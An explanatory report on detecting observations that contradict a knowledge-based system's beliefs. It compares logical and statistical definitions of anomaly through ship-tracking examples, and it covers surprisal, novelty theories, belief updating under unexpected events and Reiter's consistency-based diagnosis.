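# Detecting observations that contradict a system's own beliefs: anomaly and novelty detection in knowledge-based AI

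## What it means for an observation to contradict a system's beliefs

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that do not fit what a system has reason to expect. Banks use it to catch card fraud, and factories use it to catch failing machines. Most anomaly detection is statistical. A program learns from past data what is usual and flags whatever is rare. A knowledge-based system instead holds explicit statements about the world, such as "no ship sails faster than 60 knots". These statements are the system's "beliefs", meaning that it treats them as true when it reasons. It can treat an observation as anomalous because the observation and the statements cannot all be true.

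*When lookout sees crackle* (2026), a paper on statistical detection, notes that no definition of an anomaly is widely accepted and quotes two old ones. Hawkins (1980) defined an anomaly as an observation that deviates so far from the others that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. Barnett and Lewis (1978) defined it as an observation that appears inconsistent with the rest of the data. By "inconsistent" they meant out of line with other data points. Logicians use the word in a stricter sense, which requires a few definitions.

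### Knowledge bases, observations and consistency

A knowledge base is a set of statements, usually facts and rules in a formal language, that a system treats as true. For example, a small knowledge base might contain "the Anna is a tanker" and "every tanker carries a transponder". David Poole and Alan Mackworth set out the standard logic in *5.1 Propositions*, a section of their online textbook at artint.info. An interpretation assigns true or false to every elementary statement, and so describes one way the world could be. A model of a knowledge base is an interpretation that makes all its statements true. A knowledge base entails a statement if it is true in all of the knowledge base's models. These two example statements entail that the Anna carries a transponder, but not that the transponder is on, because it is on in some models and off in others.

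A set of statements is consistent if it has at least one model, meaning an interpretation in which all the statements are true. "The Anna is in Rotterdam" is consistent with "the Anna is a tanker" and inconsistent with "the Anna is not in Rotterdam". In *5.6 Proving by Contradiction*, Poole and Mackworth point out that rules which only derive new positive facts can never produce a contradiction, since an interpretation that makes every elementary statement true satisfies them all. A system with only rules like "tankers carry transponders" could therefore accept any report, including one that places a ship in two oceans at once. To make contradictions possible, the designer has to add integrity constraints, which are rules that certain things never hold together.

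An observation is a statement that the system receives from sensors, users or documents while it runs, such as "a receiver placed the Anna at Rotterdam at 10:00". Poole and Mackworth separate observations from background knowledge in *5.4 Querying the User*. According to *5.4 Knowledge Representation Issues*, from the textbook's second edition, many reasoning frameworks add observations to the background knowledge, while others, such as probabilistic reasoning, treat them separately. The separation matters for detecting anomalies because, if a system merges each report into its beliefs on arrival, the later of two conflicting reports always looks like the anomaly, purely because it came second.

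Whether an observation contradicts a system's beliefs can also depend on how the system treats missing statements. Under the open-world assumption, a statement that the knowledge base neither contains nor entails is unknown, while under the closed-world assumption it is false. Suppose a harbour register lists the vessels in port and omits the Anna. A closed-world system concludes that the Anna is not in port, while an open-world system concludes nothing. If a camera then shows the Anna at the quay, the sighting contradicts only the closed-world system's beliefs. That contradiction can easily be lost, because conclusions drawn from an omission disappear once the missing statement is added. In artint.info's *5.7 Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a system that has no information about a resort's position infers that the resort is away from the beach, and drops the inference without any conflict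 when told otherwise. Likewise, a harbour system that copies the camera's sighting straight into the register no longer has any belief for the sighting to contradict.

### Two definitions

The logical definition of an anomaly and the statistical one can now stand side by side.

- Let K be a consistent knowledge base. An observation o is anomalous if K ∪ {o} is inconsistent, that is, if K and o cannot all be true.
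- Let p be a probability model. An observation o is anomalous if p(o) < τ, where τ is a threshold that somebody has chosen.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the statistical definition in nearly this form, with p as the true distribution of normal behaviour. *Anomaly detection using surprisals* (Hyndman and Frazier, 2026) allows p to be a model that is partly wrong, and scores each observation by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. The logical definition requires K to be consistent. If K contradicted itself, K ∪ {o} would have no model whatever o was, and every observation would count as an anomaly.

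The definitions differ in what an alarm proves. True statements cannot contradict each other, so if o contradicts K, at least one statement in K or o is false. A low probability does not prove that any statement is false, because rare things do happen. In Hyndman and Frazier's method, the user picks a rate α, and when every observation is normal, the method still flags a share α of them. At α = 0.01, a million normal reports would produce about ten thousand alarms.

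If p assigns probability zero to everything that K excludes, every contradiction falls below any positive threshold. The statistical definition then covers everything the logical one does, along with much that is merely rare. But such a p is hard to obtain. Ruff and colleagues observe that the true law of normal behaviour is available in only a few settings, such as some laws of physics, and that sometimes a user specifies it, as with legal rules. Otherwise a program estimates p from data, and nothing guarantees that the estimate respects the rules in K.

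### Three ships

One example is a system that monitors shipping using observations from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio transponders that international rules require on passenger ships and on vessels above 300 gross tons. Each AIS message carries an identifier, a position, a speed and a course.

Two position reports carry the same ship identifier, one from Rotterdam at 10:00 and one from Singapore at 11:00 by the same clock. Each report is ordinary on its own, since both ports are among the world's busiest. But the ports are about 10,500 kilometres apart by the shortest path, so a single ship would have needed a speed of more than 5,000 knots. If K contains the distance, a speed limit of 60 knots and the belief that one identifier belongs to one ship, then K and the pair of reports are inconsistent. Removing any of the three beliefs removes the contradiction. Without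 the last, for instance, two ships could be using the same identifier and both reporting their positions correctly.

The statistical definition can also cover this case, given the right model. Ruff and colleagues describe group anomalies, in which each point is normal on its own but the set of points is improbable under their joint distribution. A model of a ship's successive positions and their times should detect the Rotterdam–Singapore pair, which a model of single positions would miss.

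Suppose a small vessel calls at a remote port where nothing like it has called for years. The call is lawful and K has no rule against it, so the report is consistent with K and is anomalous only under the statistical definition. Whether a report contradicts K can also depend on how the system treats statements missing from K. Suppose K lists the ports that the vessel has permission to use, along with a rule that vessels call only where they have permission. If the remote port is not on the list, a closed-world system concludes that the vessel lacks permission and finds a contradiction, but an open-world system does not, because the vessel may have permission that K doesn't list.

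A ferry that normally sails between Dover and Calais turns up at Dunkirk. This would contradict a rule that the ferry is *always* at Dover, at Calais or between them, but someone who knows ferries would not write that rule, since weather and strikes divert them. A harbour master's belief is closer to a default rule, which holds normally but allows exceptions such as this one. *Outlier Detection by Logic Programming* (Angiulli, Greco and Palopoli, 2004) describes the same situation in a computer network, where a machine is down although the background knowledge does not predict it, yet no inconsistency follows. Probability does not settle the ferry's case either, because the sighting is improbable under a model of this one ferry but unremarkable under a model of Channel ferries in general.

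People who build ship monitors encounter all three cases. In *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies*, Hwang, Seo and colleagues (2026) start from an older list of five suspicious behaviours: leaving a standard route, unexpected AIS activity, unexpected port arrival, close approach to another vessel, and entry into a restricted area. The Rotterdam–Singapore jump is unexpected AIS activity, the remote call is an unexpected arrival, and the Dunkirk sighting could count as an unexpected arrival or a departure from the route. Hwang and colleagues report that earlier studies labelled anomalies either by rarity or by rules and expert judgement. They argue that labelling by rarity overlooks events that matter in practice, such as near misses between ships, and that expert rules take a lot of work to maintain and are hard to generalise.

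The rule-based approach is well established. *Data integrity vs. inference accuracy in large AIS datasets* (2025) describes earlier work that took rules from technical specifications and expert knowledge, wrote them in logic, and used them to trigger alerts. *A Novel Evaluation Metric for Unsupervised Learning in AIS-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* (2026) defines a "position jump" as a displacement between consecutive messages that breaks a vessel's kinematic limits. It also flags messages whose stated speed contradicts the speed implied by the positions.

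Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, ran essentially the Rotterdam–Singapore check on more than 367,000 vessels, using data from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They treated each identifier as one vessel and flagged speeds above 60 knots, positions on land, and positions more than 5 kilometres from where a motion model predicted the ship would be. The speed limit is generous, because large commercial ships stay well below 30 knots and fast patrol craft sprint at 35 to 45. It is based on knowledge of ships, whereas the 5-kilometre limit came from the data, in which 98.5% of the prediction errors were smaller. Working detectors freely mix the two definitions in this way. The checks found 17,936 episodes of implausible motion on 2,663 vessels, 45% of them from speed violations, 52% from departures from the predicted track and 3% from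 positions on land.

### What comes after the alarm

The term "anomaly detection" often covers four different tasks. The first is detecting a contradiction, which in the Rotterdam–Singapore case establishes only that some statement is false. The second is explaining it by finding which statements conflict and what could have caused the conflict, such as a counterfeit GPS signal, a broken transponder, a crew that falsifies its position, or a second ship with the same identifier. Third, a person or the system must decide which statement is wrong. If two ships share the identifier, both reports are true and the false statement is in the knowledge base. The fourth task is changing the beliefs. The system might discard a report, or it might weaken the rule that one identifier means one ship, in which case every other conclusion that depended on the rule needs to be rechecked.

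Raymaker and colleagues deliberately separate detection from explanation. Their first stage flags implausible motion without attributing a cause. The second stage looks for other ships with the same problem at the same place and time, because a counterfeit GPS signal strong enough to mislead one receiver also misleads others nearby. It found 31 persistent zones of interference, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of GPS spoofing, the broadcasting of counterfeit signals. If only one ship is affected, the pipeline classifies it as falsifying its own position or as faulty. If the identifier stays the same while the ship's name, call sign or flag changes, the identifier has likely been reused. In that case, the pipeline's own starting assumption that each identifier belongs to one vessel is wrong.

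A novelty is a lasting change in the world, or a new kind of thing in it, that the system's model does not cover. It also calls for a different response from a single bad observation. The system can keep its beliefs about the ferry's route if a storm diverts the ferry to Dunkirk once, but those beliefs are out of date if the company has moved the service there. Ruff and colleagues illustrate the statistical version of this distinction with a model of cats, for which a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed is an outlier, and a new breed is a novelty that requires updating the model. They then drop the distinction because they consider the detection methods essentially the same.

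A single observation can't show whether it is a one-off exception or the start of a lasting change. A ship's first arrival at Dunkirk under a new timetable, for example, looks just like a diversion. Telling them apart takes repetition or outside information, such as the timetable itself. Raymaker and colleagues use repetition, confirming an episode only when at least 70% of a ship's reports in a half-hour window are anomalous. In one of their zones, in the Red Sea near Sudan, they found spoofing in data from January 2025. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground there in May 2025 after a spoofing incident. An analyst who had dismissed each January report as a passing glitch would have missed a lasting change in how reliable GPS was for ships in those waters.

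### An older use of the word, for flaws in the rules

Researchers who verify expert systems, programs that encode specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, use "anomaly" differently, to mean a flaw in the rule base itself. Preece and Shinghal (1994), in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, sort these flaws into four types. Redundant rules can be removed without changing what the system can infer. Ambivalent rules produce contradictory conclusions for some permissible input. For example, they might derive that a patient is both male and pregnant, despite a constraint that no patient can be both. Circular rules make a conclusion depend on itself. A deficient rule base lacks a rule for some input that could occur.

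Preece and Shinghal say that such anomalies are symptoms of probable errors, not errors in themselves. They ran a checking program, COVER, on five rule bases that their developers considered finished, and found many anomalies. One rule in a NASA fault-diagnosis system could never fire because its author had written "off" instead of "on", which made its conditions impossible to satisfy together. In a British health-care planning system, one rule set a homeless patient's "going home" entry to "no" and another set it to "irrelevant". Other anomalies were harmless, such as missing rules for situations in which the designers wanted the system to do nothing.

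Verification of this kind needs no incoming data. It checks the rules against every input that could legitimately arrive, whereas a conflict with an observation concerns one input that did arrive. Redundant and circular rules have no counterpart among observations, but contradictory rules do, which is where the two senses of "anomaly" overlap. In *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies*, Zhang and Luqi (1999) take the rules "if p then q" and "if p then not q". The pair is consistent as long as p is true of nothing, and becomes inconsistent when a single fact makes p true. Zhang and Luqi call this consistency temporary and attribute the inconsistency to the rules rather than to the fact that exposes it.

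Suppose K contains two rules for a strait, that tankers keep to the northern lane and that ships drawing more than 20 metres keep to the southern one, and a constraint that no ship is in both lanes. If a tanker drawing more than 20 metres arrives, an accurate report of its type and draught is inconsistent with K. The logical definition then classes the report as the anomaly, even though the report is true and the rules are wrong. A verification program could have found the conflict in advance, but it would have had to trace every chain of rules that a permissible input might trigger. That search is intractable in the worst case, though Preece and Shinghal found it feasible on their five systems, where the chains were short.

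## The statistical view: an anomaly is an improbable observation

The main practical advantage of the statistical definition is that nobody has to foresee what will go wrong. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that defining anomalies by hand is laborious and sometimes impossible, and that improbable situations are the natural candidates for a program to detect instead. A harbour authority with no list of suspicious behaviours can still collect a year of ship reports, fit a probability model to them, and inspect whatever the model assigns a low probability.

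The authority doesn't need examples of past anomalies either, which helps because labelled ones are scarce. *A Novel Evaluation Metric for Unsupervised Learning in AIS-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* uses the Isolation Forest algorithm for this reason. The algorithm repeatedly splits the data at a random value of a random feature. A report that differs from the rest tends to end up alone after a few splits, and fewer splits give it a higher anomaly score.

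Scores also come in degrees, so an officer with time to check fifty reports a day can take the fifty highest. Contradictions don't allow this ranking, because a report either contradicts a knowledge base or does not. Statistical models can also tolerate noise. If positioning errors shift a ship by 70 metres between two messages sent two seconds apart, the errors alone imply a speed of 68 knots. That speed contradicts a strict 60-knot limit, but a model that has learned the normal size of positioning errors gives it an ordinary score.

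### Surprisal and the ships

The surprisal of an observation o under a model p is −log₂ p(o), measured in bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further bit halves the probability. Because the logarithm turns products into sums, the surprisals of independent observations add. Flagging observations above a surprisal threshold is equivalent to flagging those below a probability threshold.

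Suppose 5% of reports come from Rotterdam, 5% from Singapore, and 0.01% from the remote port where the small vessel made its lawful call.

| Observation | Probability under the model | Surprisal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A report from Rotterdam | 1 in 20 | 4.3 bits |
| A report from Singapore | 1 in 20 | 4.3 bits |
| Both, treated as independent | 1 in 400 | 8.6 bits |
| A report from the remote port | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits |

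With a threshold of 10 bits, or a probability of about one in a thousand, a detector that scores each report separately flags the lawful call and passes both reports in the impossible pair. The pair's combined score is 8.6 bits, which is still below the threshold.

A statistician would reply that the detector needs the model of successive positions mentioned earlier, with the speed between them as a feature. If that model assigns a total probability of one in a billion to speeds above 60 knots, the Rotterdam–Singapore pair has a surprisal of at least about 30 bits, far more than the remote call. If it assigns those speeds zero probability, the surprisal is infinite.

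### The knowledge built into the features

The reply works, but it brings in knowledge. *A Novel Evaluation Metric* groups the messages by identifier, sorts them by time, computes the distance between consecutive positions along the Earth's curved surface, and divides by the time elapsed. It limits a position jump to V_max · Δt, where V_max is the vessel's maximum speed and Δt is the time between messages. Grouping by identifier assumes that each identifier belongs to one ship, dividing by the elapsed time assumes that the clocks agree, and V_max is a fact about ships. The knowledge base K needed much the same beliefs for the pair to be a contradiction.

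A flexible enough model might learn from raw sequences that ships do not cross the world in an hour, without being given a speed limit. Someone would still have to decide which messages form a sequence. The model would also need clean data, and Raymaker and colleagues found implausible tracks in real AIS data. A model trained on such data without cleaning will treat impossible jumps as rare but possible events.

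Other ship monitors add knowledge more explicitly. *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps* (Oliva, Tomei and Setola, 2026) maps navigable routes in the Baltic Sea and projects each voyage onto the map. The method measures how far the ship strayed from the nominal path, how efficient its route was, and how close it came to submarine cables. Its classifier reached an AUROC of 0.837 on voyages held out from training, meaning that it scored a random anomalous voyage above a random normal one about 84% of the time. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) uses autoencoders, networks that compress an input and rebuild it, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of an anomaly. Adding the vessel's type and navigational status improved detection of anomalies that depend on context. Even with an unchanged autoencoder,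 setting a separate threshold for each context made the alarms more relevant.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this dependence on human choices does not go away with more data. Their result concerns continuous quantities, for which a model gives a probability density (probability per unit of the quantity). Take ferries that cross 60 nautical miles, with crossing times spread evenly between one and six hours. In terms of time, the density is 1/5 per hour throughout, so no crossing is more anomalous than any other. Now describe the same crossings by their speed, v = 60/t. The density becomes

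p(v) = (1/5) · |dt/dv| = 12/v²,

which is 0.12 per knot at 10 knots and 0.0033 at 60 knots. A detector with a threshold of 0.01 flags every crossing faster than about 35 knots. The data and the information in them have not changed, and both densities are exactly right.

Le Lan and Dinh show that for almost any scoring of the data points, some reversible change of coordinates makes the density equal to that score. With two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. They argue that even default coordinates are arbitrary, since they depend on things like how an engineer tuned the camera. In one example, they construct a mostly black image with a few white pixels that a person would pick out at once. The white pixels occupy such a narrow range of colour values that their density equals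 that of the black ones, and a perfect density model flags a shade of dark grey instead.

The probability of a discrete event, such as a call at a particular port, depends on how the modeller divides up the possibilities, though not on the choice of coordinates. If Rotterdam has 500 equally busy berths and the model counts each one as its own destination, a call at any one berth has a probability of one in 10,000, which makes it as surprising as a call at the remote port.

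One remedy that Le Lan and Dinh discuss is to score each point by the ratio of two densities, one for normal data and one for a background of possible anomalies. The ratio stays the same under any reversible change of coordinates. But someone must then state how anomalies are distributed, and the statistical approach was meant to make such foresight unnecessary. The approach still saves people from writing many rules, often the tedious ones.

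### Predictive coding

Instead of choosing features by hand, a designer can let the detector learn them. Neuroscience offers a well-developed account of how brains might do this. According to predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its own input, and dedicated error neurons carry the difference between the input and the prediction. Learning adjusts the connections to make the errors smaller, so something familiar produces little error activity and something new produces a lot. Li, Tang and Bogacz (2025), in *Predictive Coding Model Detects Novelty on Different Levels of Representation Hierarchy*, tested whether this by-product of learning is good enough to explain human recognition memory. (They use "novelty" for anything not seen before, a wider sense than a lasting change in the world.)

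Their simplest network predicts each pixel x_i of an image from all the other pixels. Its total error, or energy, is

E(x) = ½ ‖x − Wx − ν‖²,

where the learned weights W and offsets ν produce the prediction Wx + ν. Li and colleagues treat this energy as a measure of surprisal. After training, they present an image and read off the energy, with high values signalling novelty. Their benchmark was a classic experiment in which people viewed 10,000 pictures and could then tell a seen picture from an unseen one with 83% accuracy. The network matched human performance on natural images. Several rival models did about as well on images of random, unrelated pixels, but deteriorated badly once the pixels were correlated, as they are in photographs.

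Correlation matters here for the same reason as in the Rotterdam–Singapore case, where both ports were busy but the voyage was impossible. In a photograph, a dark pixel usually has dark neighbours, so a dark pixel among bright ones is surprising even though dark pixels are common. A network that predicts each part from the rest detects such combinations.

Li and colleagues also trained a network with several layers on 100 handwritten images of the digit 4, then tested it on the same images, new 4s, and other digits. At the bottom layer, new 4s produced clearly more error than familiar ones, with a separation of about two standard deviations. At the top layer that difference almost vanished, while 5s still produced high errors. A new 4 is therefore novel at the bottom layer but familiar at the top. People who use learned features must still choose a representation, but they do so later, when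 they decide which layer's errors to use.

The theory is less secure as an account of the brain than as an algorithm. Neurons in several memory-related regions do respond less as a stimulus repeats, which fits the model. But *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* (2026) cautions that responses to short-term surprises, such as a B after a run of As, are often hard to distinguish from adaptation, in which neurons respond less to a repeated input without predicting anything. Responses to surprises that depend on a wider context are better evidence, because adaptation does not cause them.

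### A formal theory of novelty

So far the question has been how improbable an observation is under a model. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, ask what an observation could be novel *relative to*, and find that the answer has several parts. Their framework takes the following as given:

- a world, which is in some state w at each moment;
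- a perceptual operator, which turns the state of the world into what the agent observes, and which covers sensors and any processing outside the agent;
- an agent, which maps each observation to an internal state and an action;
- a record E of all the world states that the agent has experienced, kept outside the agent and independent of what it remembers;
- measures of dissimilarity, D, each with a threshold δ, for comparing world states and for comparing observations;
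- measures of regret, meaning how much worse an action turned out than the best available one.

A world state w′ is a *world novelty* if its difference D(w, w′) from every state w in the record E exceeds the threshold δ. The test for an *observation novelty* is the same, except that D compares what the agent would observe. An *agent novelty* is an observation that the agent cannot assign to any internal state, or that it assigns to one reserved for novelties.

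The useful cases are those where these tests disagree. If the world has changed but the observations look the same, Boult and colleagues call the novelty imperceptible. If the world has not changed but the observation is new, they call the novelty faux, as with a transmission glitch in a familiar scene. By this classification, a counterfeit GPS signal that makes a moored ship appear at sea would be a faux novelty if the world state covers only ships, and a real one if it also covers radio transmitters. A novelty is ignored when the agent fails to register it, and managed when it causes almost no regret.

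Boult and colleagues use the example of CartPole, a standard test problem in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Gravity, the masses, the pole's length and the strength of each push are hidden. They compare two worlds by putting both in the same observed state, applying the same push, and averaging the squared difference between the resulting observations over many states. Under this measure, starting the pole at a different angle doesn't count as novel, because the physics is the same.

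In a cart-and-pole experiment, researchers gave an agent wrong values for the hidden quantities. As expected, its predictions got worse as the error in the push strength grew. To the researchers' surprise, its performance hardly suffered over a wide range of wrong values for push strength, gravity or pole length. A steady sideways force on the cart did hurt performance, because it changes which push is correct. An alarm based on prediction error would therefore go off for many changes that the agent can safely ignore.

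The framework provides terms for describing novelty but no method for detecting it. Only an observer with access to the true world states can compute world novelty, so the agent has to approximate it. Boult and colleagues also say that each choice of dissimilarity and threshold yields a different theory of novelty. *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* (2021) gives the example of a live fish in a desert, which is surprising but not inherently new to an agent that knows about fish and deserts. Under Boult and colleagues' definition, whether the fish is a world novelty depends on whether D compares individual objects or whole scenes. D can be statistical, but it can also include hierarchies of concepts, so improbability is only one possible criterion for novelty.

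### When every hypothesis is wrong

An agent that has detected something surprising must decide how much to change its beliefs. In *Metacognitive Mechanisms for Novelty Processing*, Burachas, Grigsby and colleagues propose a cascade based on predictive coding. The agent first re-estimates the current situation, such as where the ship is. If the error persists, it adjusts the parameters of its model, such as how often ferries divert. If that fails too, it rebuilds the model, a step for which ordinary probability theory has no rules. They describe how an agent might do this but have not yet built one.

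Bayes' rule is the standard way to update beliefs. It sets the new probability of a hypothesis h after an observation o to

p(h | o) = p(o | h) · p(h) / p(o).

A hypothesis that starts at probability zero stays there whatever the agent observes. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about the Dover–Calais ferry, that storms divert it rarely and that they divert it often. If the company moves the service to Dunkirk, each sighting there will shift the agent's belief towards frequent diversions, and no number of sightings will lead it to conclude that the route has changed. If every hypothesis gives an observation probability zero, then p(o) = 0 and Bayes' rule divides by zero. An agent certain that no ship exceeds 60 knots, that identifiers are unique and that position reports are correct therefore cannot use Bayes' rule to update on the report from Singapore.

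*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2012) gives a rule that covers both expected and unexpected events. The agent has a set of theories, each a probability distribution over what might happen. It also has a ranking ρ that gives each theory a plausibility, and a threshold ε.

1. The agent adopts the most plausible theory and acts on that theory alone.
2. When it learns that an event A has happened, it checks the probability π(A) that its current theory π gave to A. If π(A) is above ε, it updates π by Bayes' rule.
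3. If π(A) is at or below ε, it reopens the choice. It selects the theory with the largest product ρ(π) · π(A), and updates that one by Bayes' rule.

Suppose an agent has a threshold of ε = 0.05 and two theories about the ferry. Under the Calais timetable, with plausibility 0.92, the ferry arrives at Calais on 99% of days and at Dunkirk on 1%. Under the Dunkirk timetable, with plausibility 0.08, it arrives at Dunkirk on 95% of days and at Calais on 5%. Arrivals on different days are independent. The agent starts with the Calais timetable, and one morning the ferry arrives at Dunkirk. Under the current theory, this had a probability of 0.01, which is below the threshold. Plausibility times probability is 0.92 × 0.01 = 0.0092 for the Calais timetable and 0.08 × 0.95 = 0.076 for the Dunkirk one, so the agent switches to the Dunkirk timetable and now expects the ferry at Dunkirk tomorrow with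 95% probability.

If the ferry is back at Calais the next day, the products for the two days together are about 0.0091 for the Calais timetable and 0.0038 for the Dunkirk one, so the agent returns to the Calais timetable. An observation can also cross the threshold without causing a switch. If the Dunkirk timetable had started with a plausibility of only 0.005, its product would have been 0.0048, against 0.00995 for the Calais timetable. The agent would then have kept the Calais timetable and treated the sighting as a diversion.

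A conventional Bayesian who held both theories from the start, weighted by plausibility, would also have coped, and would assign Dunkirk tomorrow a probability of 85%. In the working-paper version, Ortoleva (2010) accepts that a standard Bayesian would average over all the theories, but argues that real decision-makers rarely do, because considering many models is demanding. His example is an investor who relies on one economic model and looks for another only after a financial crisis to which the model gave a very low probability.

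With ε = 0, the rule agrees with Bayes wherever Bayes applies and also handles events of probability zero. *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) illustrates such events with a coin. The agent gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, then learns that the coin landed on neither face. Bayes' rule is undefined, so the agent moves to a reserve distribution, in which the coin stands on one of two edges with probabilities 7/8 and 1/8. Dominiak and colleagues also prove that Ortoleva's agents behave exactly like agents that move to the closest belief compatible with the news, for some measure of closeness, so dropping a theory can be the smallest change by the agent's own measure.

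With ε above zero, the agent sometimes departs from Bayes' rule when it could have followed it. A classical objection is that its plans can then become inconsistent over time, and a clever opponent can offer it a Dutch book, a series of bets that guarantees it a loss. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, shows that these losses are small if the agent changes its model only rarely. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that some non-Bayesian rules can outperform Bayes' rule when none of an agent's hypotheses is correct. An agent facing a real novelty is in that position, so a small risk of losing bets seems acceptable.

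The first of three limitations for anomaly detection is that the threshold depends on how finely the agent describes events. "The ferry arrived at Dunkirk" may have a probability of 1%, but "the ferry arrived at berth 4 at 10:03" has a tiny probability under any timetable. An agent that records such details would reconsider its choice of theory at every arrival.

The rule also selects only among theories that the agent already has. For possibilities that nobody had conceived of, economists have proposed "reverse Bayesianism", under which the old hypotheses keep their relative likelihoods when a new one is added. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, participants did not systematically deviate from this pattern when the new situation contained elements of the old one. Reverse Bayesianism does not specify where the new hypothesis comes from or how much probability it should get.

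Finally, Ortoleva's agent always believes what it learns. One of the model's axioms is that after the agent learns A, it considers only states of the world in which A is true. A false report of the ferry at Dunkirk would therefore change its theory just as a true one would. To doubt the report, the agent needs theories in which receivers can report false positions, and must treat the event as "a receiver placed the ferry at Dunkirk" rather than "the ferry was at Dunkirk".

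## The consistency view: an anomaly is a contradiction

A rain gauge blocked by dust or debris reports zero rainfall, which is also the most common correct reading in most places, so the fault is hard to catch by looking for improbable readings. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) makes the general point that a faulty system can look probable if it is in a common state, and a healthy system can look improbable if it is in an unusual one. But the blocked gauge's zeros may still conflict with the operator's other beliefs. Suppose one of these is the rule that several days of rain at both neighbouring stations mean rain at this one too. If both neighbours report rain all week, then their reports, the zeros, the rule and the assumption that all three gauges work cannot all be true.

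Under the consistency view, an anomaly is a contradiction of this kind. Researchers developed the theory in the 1970s and 1980s to troubleshoot electronic circuits. It covers detecting a contradiction and finding the beliefs responsible for it.

### Reiter's theory

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, starts from three things:

- SD, the system description, a set of logical statements about how the parts behave and how they connect;
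- COMPONENTS, a finite list of the parts that might fail;
- OBS, a finite set of observations.

The rules in SD describe how each part behaves *if it is not abnormal*. With AB(m) for "m is abnormal", the rule for a multiplier is

MULTIPLIER(m) ∧ ¬AB(m) → out(m) = in₁(m) × in₂(m).

The parts need not be electronic. One of Reiter's examples is the rule that an adult's heart normally beats 70 to 90 times a minute.

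The system then assumes ¬AB(c), "c is working normally", for every component c. Something is wrong if

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∈ COMPONENTS}

is inconsistent. This is the logical definition of an anomaly from the start of the report, with the knowledge base K divided into two parts. The system holds on to SD, but it can retract any of the assumptions that a component works. Each assumption acts as a default rule.

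The division also deals with a standard objection to using logic here, that a contradiction entails everything in classical logic. Suppose a system believes both "the Anna is in Rotterdam" and "the Anna is not in Rotterdam". The first statement entails "the Anna is in Rotterdam or the Anna is sinking", because an "or" statement is true if either half is true. The second statement rules out the first half, so the Anna is sinking. The same two steps would prove that she is not sinking. Logicians call this explosion. Bertossi (2026) notes in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* that no useful information follows from a model and an observation that contradict each other.

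Reiter's method avoids explosion by retracting assumptions until the remaining statements are consistent, and reasoning only from those. Reiter proves that this is possible exactly when SD and OBS are consistent with each other. If one receiver reports that the Anna is in Rotterdam, another reports that it is not, and the designer enters both reports as plain facts, retracting assumptions cannot restore consistency. The designer should instead record what each receiver reported, list the receivers as components, and add the rule that a normal receiver reports correctly. The system can then retract the assumption that a receiver is normal, whereas Ortoleva's agent could not doubt the events it learned.

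A *diagnosis* is a minimal set Δ of components such that

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c ∈ Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∉ Δ}

is consistent. "Minimal" means that no proper subset of Δ would also work. Without this condition, "everything is broken" would always count as a diagnosis whenever one exists.

### Three multipliers and two adders

The standard example is a circuit with five components. M1, M2 and M3 each multiply 3 by 2, and their outputs are X, Y and Z. A1 adds X and Y to produce F, and A2 adds Y and Z to produce G. If every component works, X, Y and Z are all 6, and F and G are both 12. An engineer measures F = 10 and G = 12 but does not measure X, Y or Z.

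A *conflict set* is a set of components that cannot all be working normally, given the observations. It is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a conflict set. This circuit has two minimal conflict sets:

- **{M1, M2, A1}.** If M1 and M2 work, X and Y are both 6. If A1 also works, F is 12, but the engineer measured 10.
- **{M1, M3, A1, A2}.** If M1 works, X is 6. If A1 also works, Y must be 4, since F is 10. If M3 works, Z is 6, and if A2 works, G is 4 + 6 = 10. But the engineer measured 12.

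The set {M1, M3, A1, A2} is surprising because G = 12 is what a healthy circuit would produce, and M1 and A1 do not feed into G. But G = 12 conflicts with a prediction that starts from the wrong value at F and runs backwards through A1. In the lecture *Mode Estimation and Model-based Diagnosis*, Williams (2010) likewise notes that the components in a conflict are not always upstream of the symptom, using a similar circuit.

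At least one member of every conflict set must be faulty, so a diagnosis must include a member of each. A set that does this is called a *hitting set*. Reiter's main theorem is that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets, and that the minimal conflict sets are enough to find them.

M1 belongs to both conflict sets, so {M1} is a diagnosis, and so is {A1} for the same reason. The only other member of {M1, M2, A1} is M2, which does not belong to the other conflict set. M2 therefore needs a partner from that set. M1 and A1 would each make the pair larger than necessary, which leaves M3 and A2. The four diagnoses are:

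| Diagnosis | X | Y | Z | What would have happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {M1} | 4 | 6 | 6 | M1 outputs 4 |
| {A1} | 6 | 6 | 6 | A1 adds 6 and 6 and outputs 10 |
| {M2, M3} | 6 | 4 | 8 | M2 outputs 4 and M3 outputs 8 |
| {M2, A2} | 6 | 4 | 6 | M2 outputs 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 and outputs 12 |

In both two-component diagnoses, one fault hides the effect of the other at G, so a correct reading does not prove that the components that produced it work.

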